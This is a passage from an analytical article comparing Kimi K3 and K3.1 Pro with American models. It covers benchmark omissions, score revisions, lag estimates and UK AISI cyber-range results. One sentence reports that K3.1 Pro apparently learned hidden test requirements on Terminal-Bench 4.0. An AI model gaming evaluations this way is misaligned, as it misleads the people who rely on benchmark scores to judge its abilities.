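Of the 35 benchmarks, 24 test vision or tool use. According to scaling01, none of them test cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, serious mathematics or long documents, and none measure how many tokens a model needs. K3 turned out to be weakest in cybersecurity and mathematics.

A later model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, reports some of the results omitted earlier. They are mixed, so the omissions don't clearly show that Moonshot was hiding bad results. On AA-LCR, a test of reasoning over long documents, K3 scored 74.7% and beat every other model in the table. On CritPt, a physics test, it scored 23.4%, behind Fable 5 (28.6%), GPT-5.6 Sol (32.3%) and even GPT-5.5 (27.1%).

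The wins over Fable 5 shrink on a closer look. Five of the 12 were by less than one percentage point, and two were on benchmarks that Moonshot had made itself. The two largest were on SWE-Marathon, a set of long programming tasks, and Terminal-Bench 2.1:

| Benchmark | Kimi K3 | Fable 5 at launch | Fable 5 in the later card | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Marathon | 42.0% | 35.0% | 35.0% | Fable 5 fell back to another model on 35% of tasks |
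| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.3% | 84.6% | 88.0% | Moonshot revised the score |

The revision cut K3's Terminal-Bench lead from 3.7 points to 0.3. The fallbacks may not explain the whole SWE-Marathon result, since Opus 4.8, the model that normally takes over from Fable 5, scored 40% by itself. Other revisions helped K3, raising its scores on Toolathlon and APEX-Agents, two tests of tool use, enough to move it past Opus 4.8 on both.

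Moonshot's test settings deserve less suspicion. Moonshot often ran K3 in its own agent software, which could have given K3 an advantage. But on the programming benchmark DeepSWE, K3 scored almost the same with that software (67.5%) as with a simple public program (67.3%). On Moonshot's in-house coding test, K3 did slightly better with Anthropic's software than with Moonshot's.

### Public and private tests

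K3 did well on some private tests, and leaked questions can't easily explain those results. *Kimi K3, and what we can still learn from the pelican benchmark* (Willison, 2026) quotes Artificial Analysis as ranking K3 behind only Fable 5 on the firm's private test of long office projects. K3 also came first on the firm's private version of AutomationBench, with 53%. Its worst result was on ExploitBench, which is public.

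A test's subject predicts K3's results better than whether its questions were secret. K3 was strong in web design, office work and programming, and weak in advanced mathematics and cyberattacks. Moonshot may have trained it hard for the first three, which is a legitimate choice, and most customers pay for that kind of work. These scores can't settle the separate dispute over whether distillation from American models contributed.

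### Stronger models that few people could use

Fable 5 was the best Anthropic model on general sale, but not the company's strongest. Fortune (2026) reported that Fable 5 was based on Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered to only a few companies. Mythos Preview had been in restricted use since the spring, and scaling01 estimates its ECI at 161 (90% interval: 158 to 166).

Adding Mythos Preview affects how far Moonshot still had to go to catch up, but not a backward-looking lag, because K3 still scored below older public models on the ECI.

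### How many months behind

| Source | Score | Method | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| scaling01 | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Launch dates of the American models just above and just below K3 | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| scaling01 | Same | Distance between fitted national trends | 2.9 months |
| Raschka | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | First closed model with at least K3's score, counted to the release of the weights | 95 days (3.1 months) |
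| Interconnects | Several | Lambert's judgement | 3 to 5 months |
| scaling01 | Preliminary ECI | Launch dates of the American models just above and just below K3 | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| scaling01 | Same | Distance between fitted national trends | 6.1 months |
| scaling01 | Same | Forward-looking, from Mythos Preview to the date Moonshot's trend reaches its level | 8.6 months |

The shortest estimate, 1.2 to 1.6 months, comes from the ages of two models. K3 scored between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, which were 49 and 37 days old. The range doesn't account for uncertainty in K3's score. If K3 had scored a couple of points lower, its nearest match could have been GPT-5.5 from April, and the estimated lag would have been nearly three months.

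That is roughly what happened on Raschka's index. The promised date for the weights, 27 July, is 95 days after 23 April, so the matching model was probably GPT-5.5. Eleven of those days are the wait between K3's launch and its weights, so the gap between China and the United States would be 84 days. Applying Raschka's rule to the Intelligence Index would give 37 days, the age of Fable 5. The 47-day difference comes from using a different index.

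The ECI estimate of the lag is longer because it depends on different abilities. By scaling01's count, agent tasks and short programming tasks make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index. The preliminary ECI used about eight benchmarks, including FrontierMath, chess puzzles and Humanity's Last Exam, but none that tested web design. It put K3 between GPT-5.3-Codex, from February, and GPT-5.4 Pro, from March.

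The choice of benchmarks probably made K3 look somewhat weaker than a fuller set would have. Before those results came in, scaling01 had used K3's Artificial Analysis score to predict an ECI of 158.3, almost three points higher. The 90% interval on the preliminary score runs from 153.9 to 158.2, a width equal to nearly four months of progress at the recent pace of 14 points a year. The range of 4.4 to 5.3 months is therefore much too narrow to be an error margin.

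On both indices, fitted trends give longer lags than comparisons with neighbouring models, because K3 scored above the trend for earlier Chinese models. The trend lines understated China's position if K3 marked a lasting acceleration, but were the better guide if it was one good release. If the trends continue, Chinese models will overtake American ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index but never on the ECI.

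The 8.6 months runs from 7 April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, to 23 December, when Moonshot's trend would reach 161. K3 came out 100 days into that period, so the forecast wait from its release was 5.3 months. The gap also depends on which model is the target. Fable 5 scored one point less than Mythos Preview and came out two months later, and the same trend would have matched it 5.6 months after its release. Using the combined trend of all Chinese developers instead of Moonshot's raises the 8.6 months to 11.

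### What a careful reader could have said in July

By the end of July, the evidence supported the conclusion that K3 was the best Chinese model yet and the voters' favourite for building web pages. Its general ability matched that of the best public American models from some time between February and May. The best single guess was that it lagged by about four months, though anything from two to six was reasonable. It was far behind in cyberattacks, and two American companies sold better models.

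Describing the gap as "a matter of weeks" was defensible for office work and web design, but not for frontier AI as a whole. Fedasiuk had a better case that the estimate of six to eight months was out of date, though that too was less certain than it seemed. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months on the ECI since 2023, and by four at the narrowest. K3's five-month gap was within that range, and it was measured on release day rather than averaged over all days.

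### What happened by December

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro in late October. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with much more computing power spent on the final stages of training. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Moonshot reported 65.7% for K3.1 Pro, 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra. The benchmark has 66 tasks, so K3.1 Pro trailed Opus 5.5 by about half a task. K3.1 Pro's score is also hard to trust because the model appears to have learned some of the hidden test requirements.

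On Raschka's index, K3.1 Pro matched Fable 5.1, so it had passed Fable 5, the model K3 couldn't beat in July. That took Moonshot about four and a half months from Fable 5's release, a month less than the trend had implied. If the Progress Index and the ECI give the same result, the forecast was too pessimistic about Moonshot. But Anthropic and OpenAI had released stronger models by then, and the lag was still 64 days when K3.1 Pro's weights came out.

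The best later evidence is from cybersecurity, K3's weakest field. In December, AISI found K3.1 Pro level with Claude Mythos 5, a June model, on three new networks with stronger defences than earlier ones. On one of them, K3.1 Pro reached the end in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Those numbers are too small to rank the two models, but they rule out a gap nearly as large as the one between K3 and the American leaders in July. Moonshot had said it reduced the new model's hacking ability before release, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026), so the result may understate what the company could build.

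Concluding from the July cyber scores that Moonshot could only copy would have proved wrong within months. Those who said the gap was "weeks" were also wrong, since AISI concluded that it had "broadly held" since its July estimate of four to seven months. Neither K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 finished AISI's hardest network. Six days earlier, Kovacs (2026) had reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the hardest network AISI had built.
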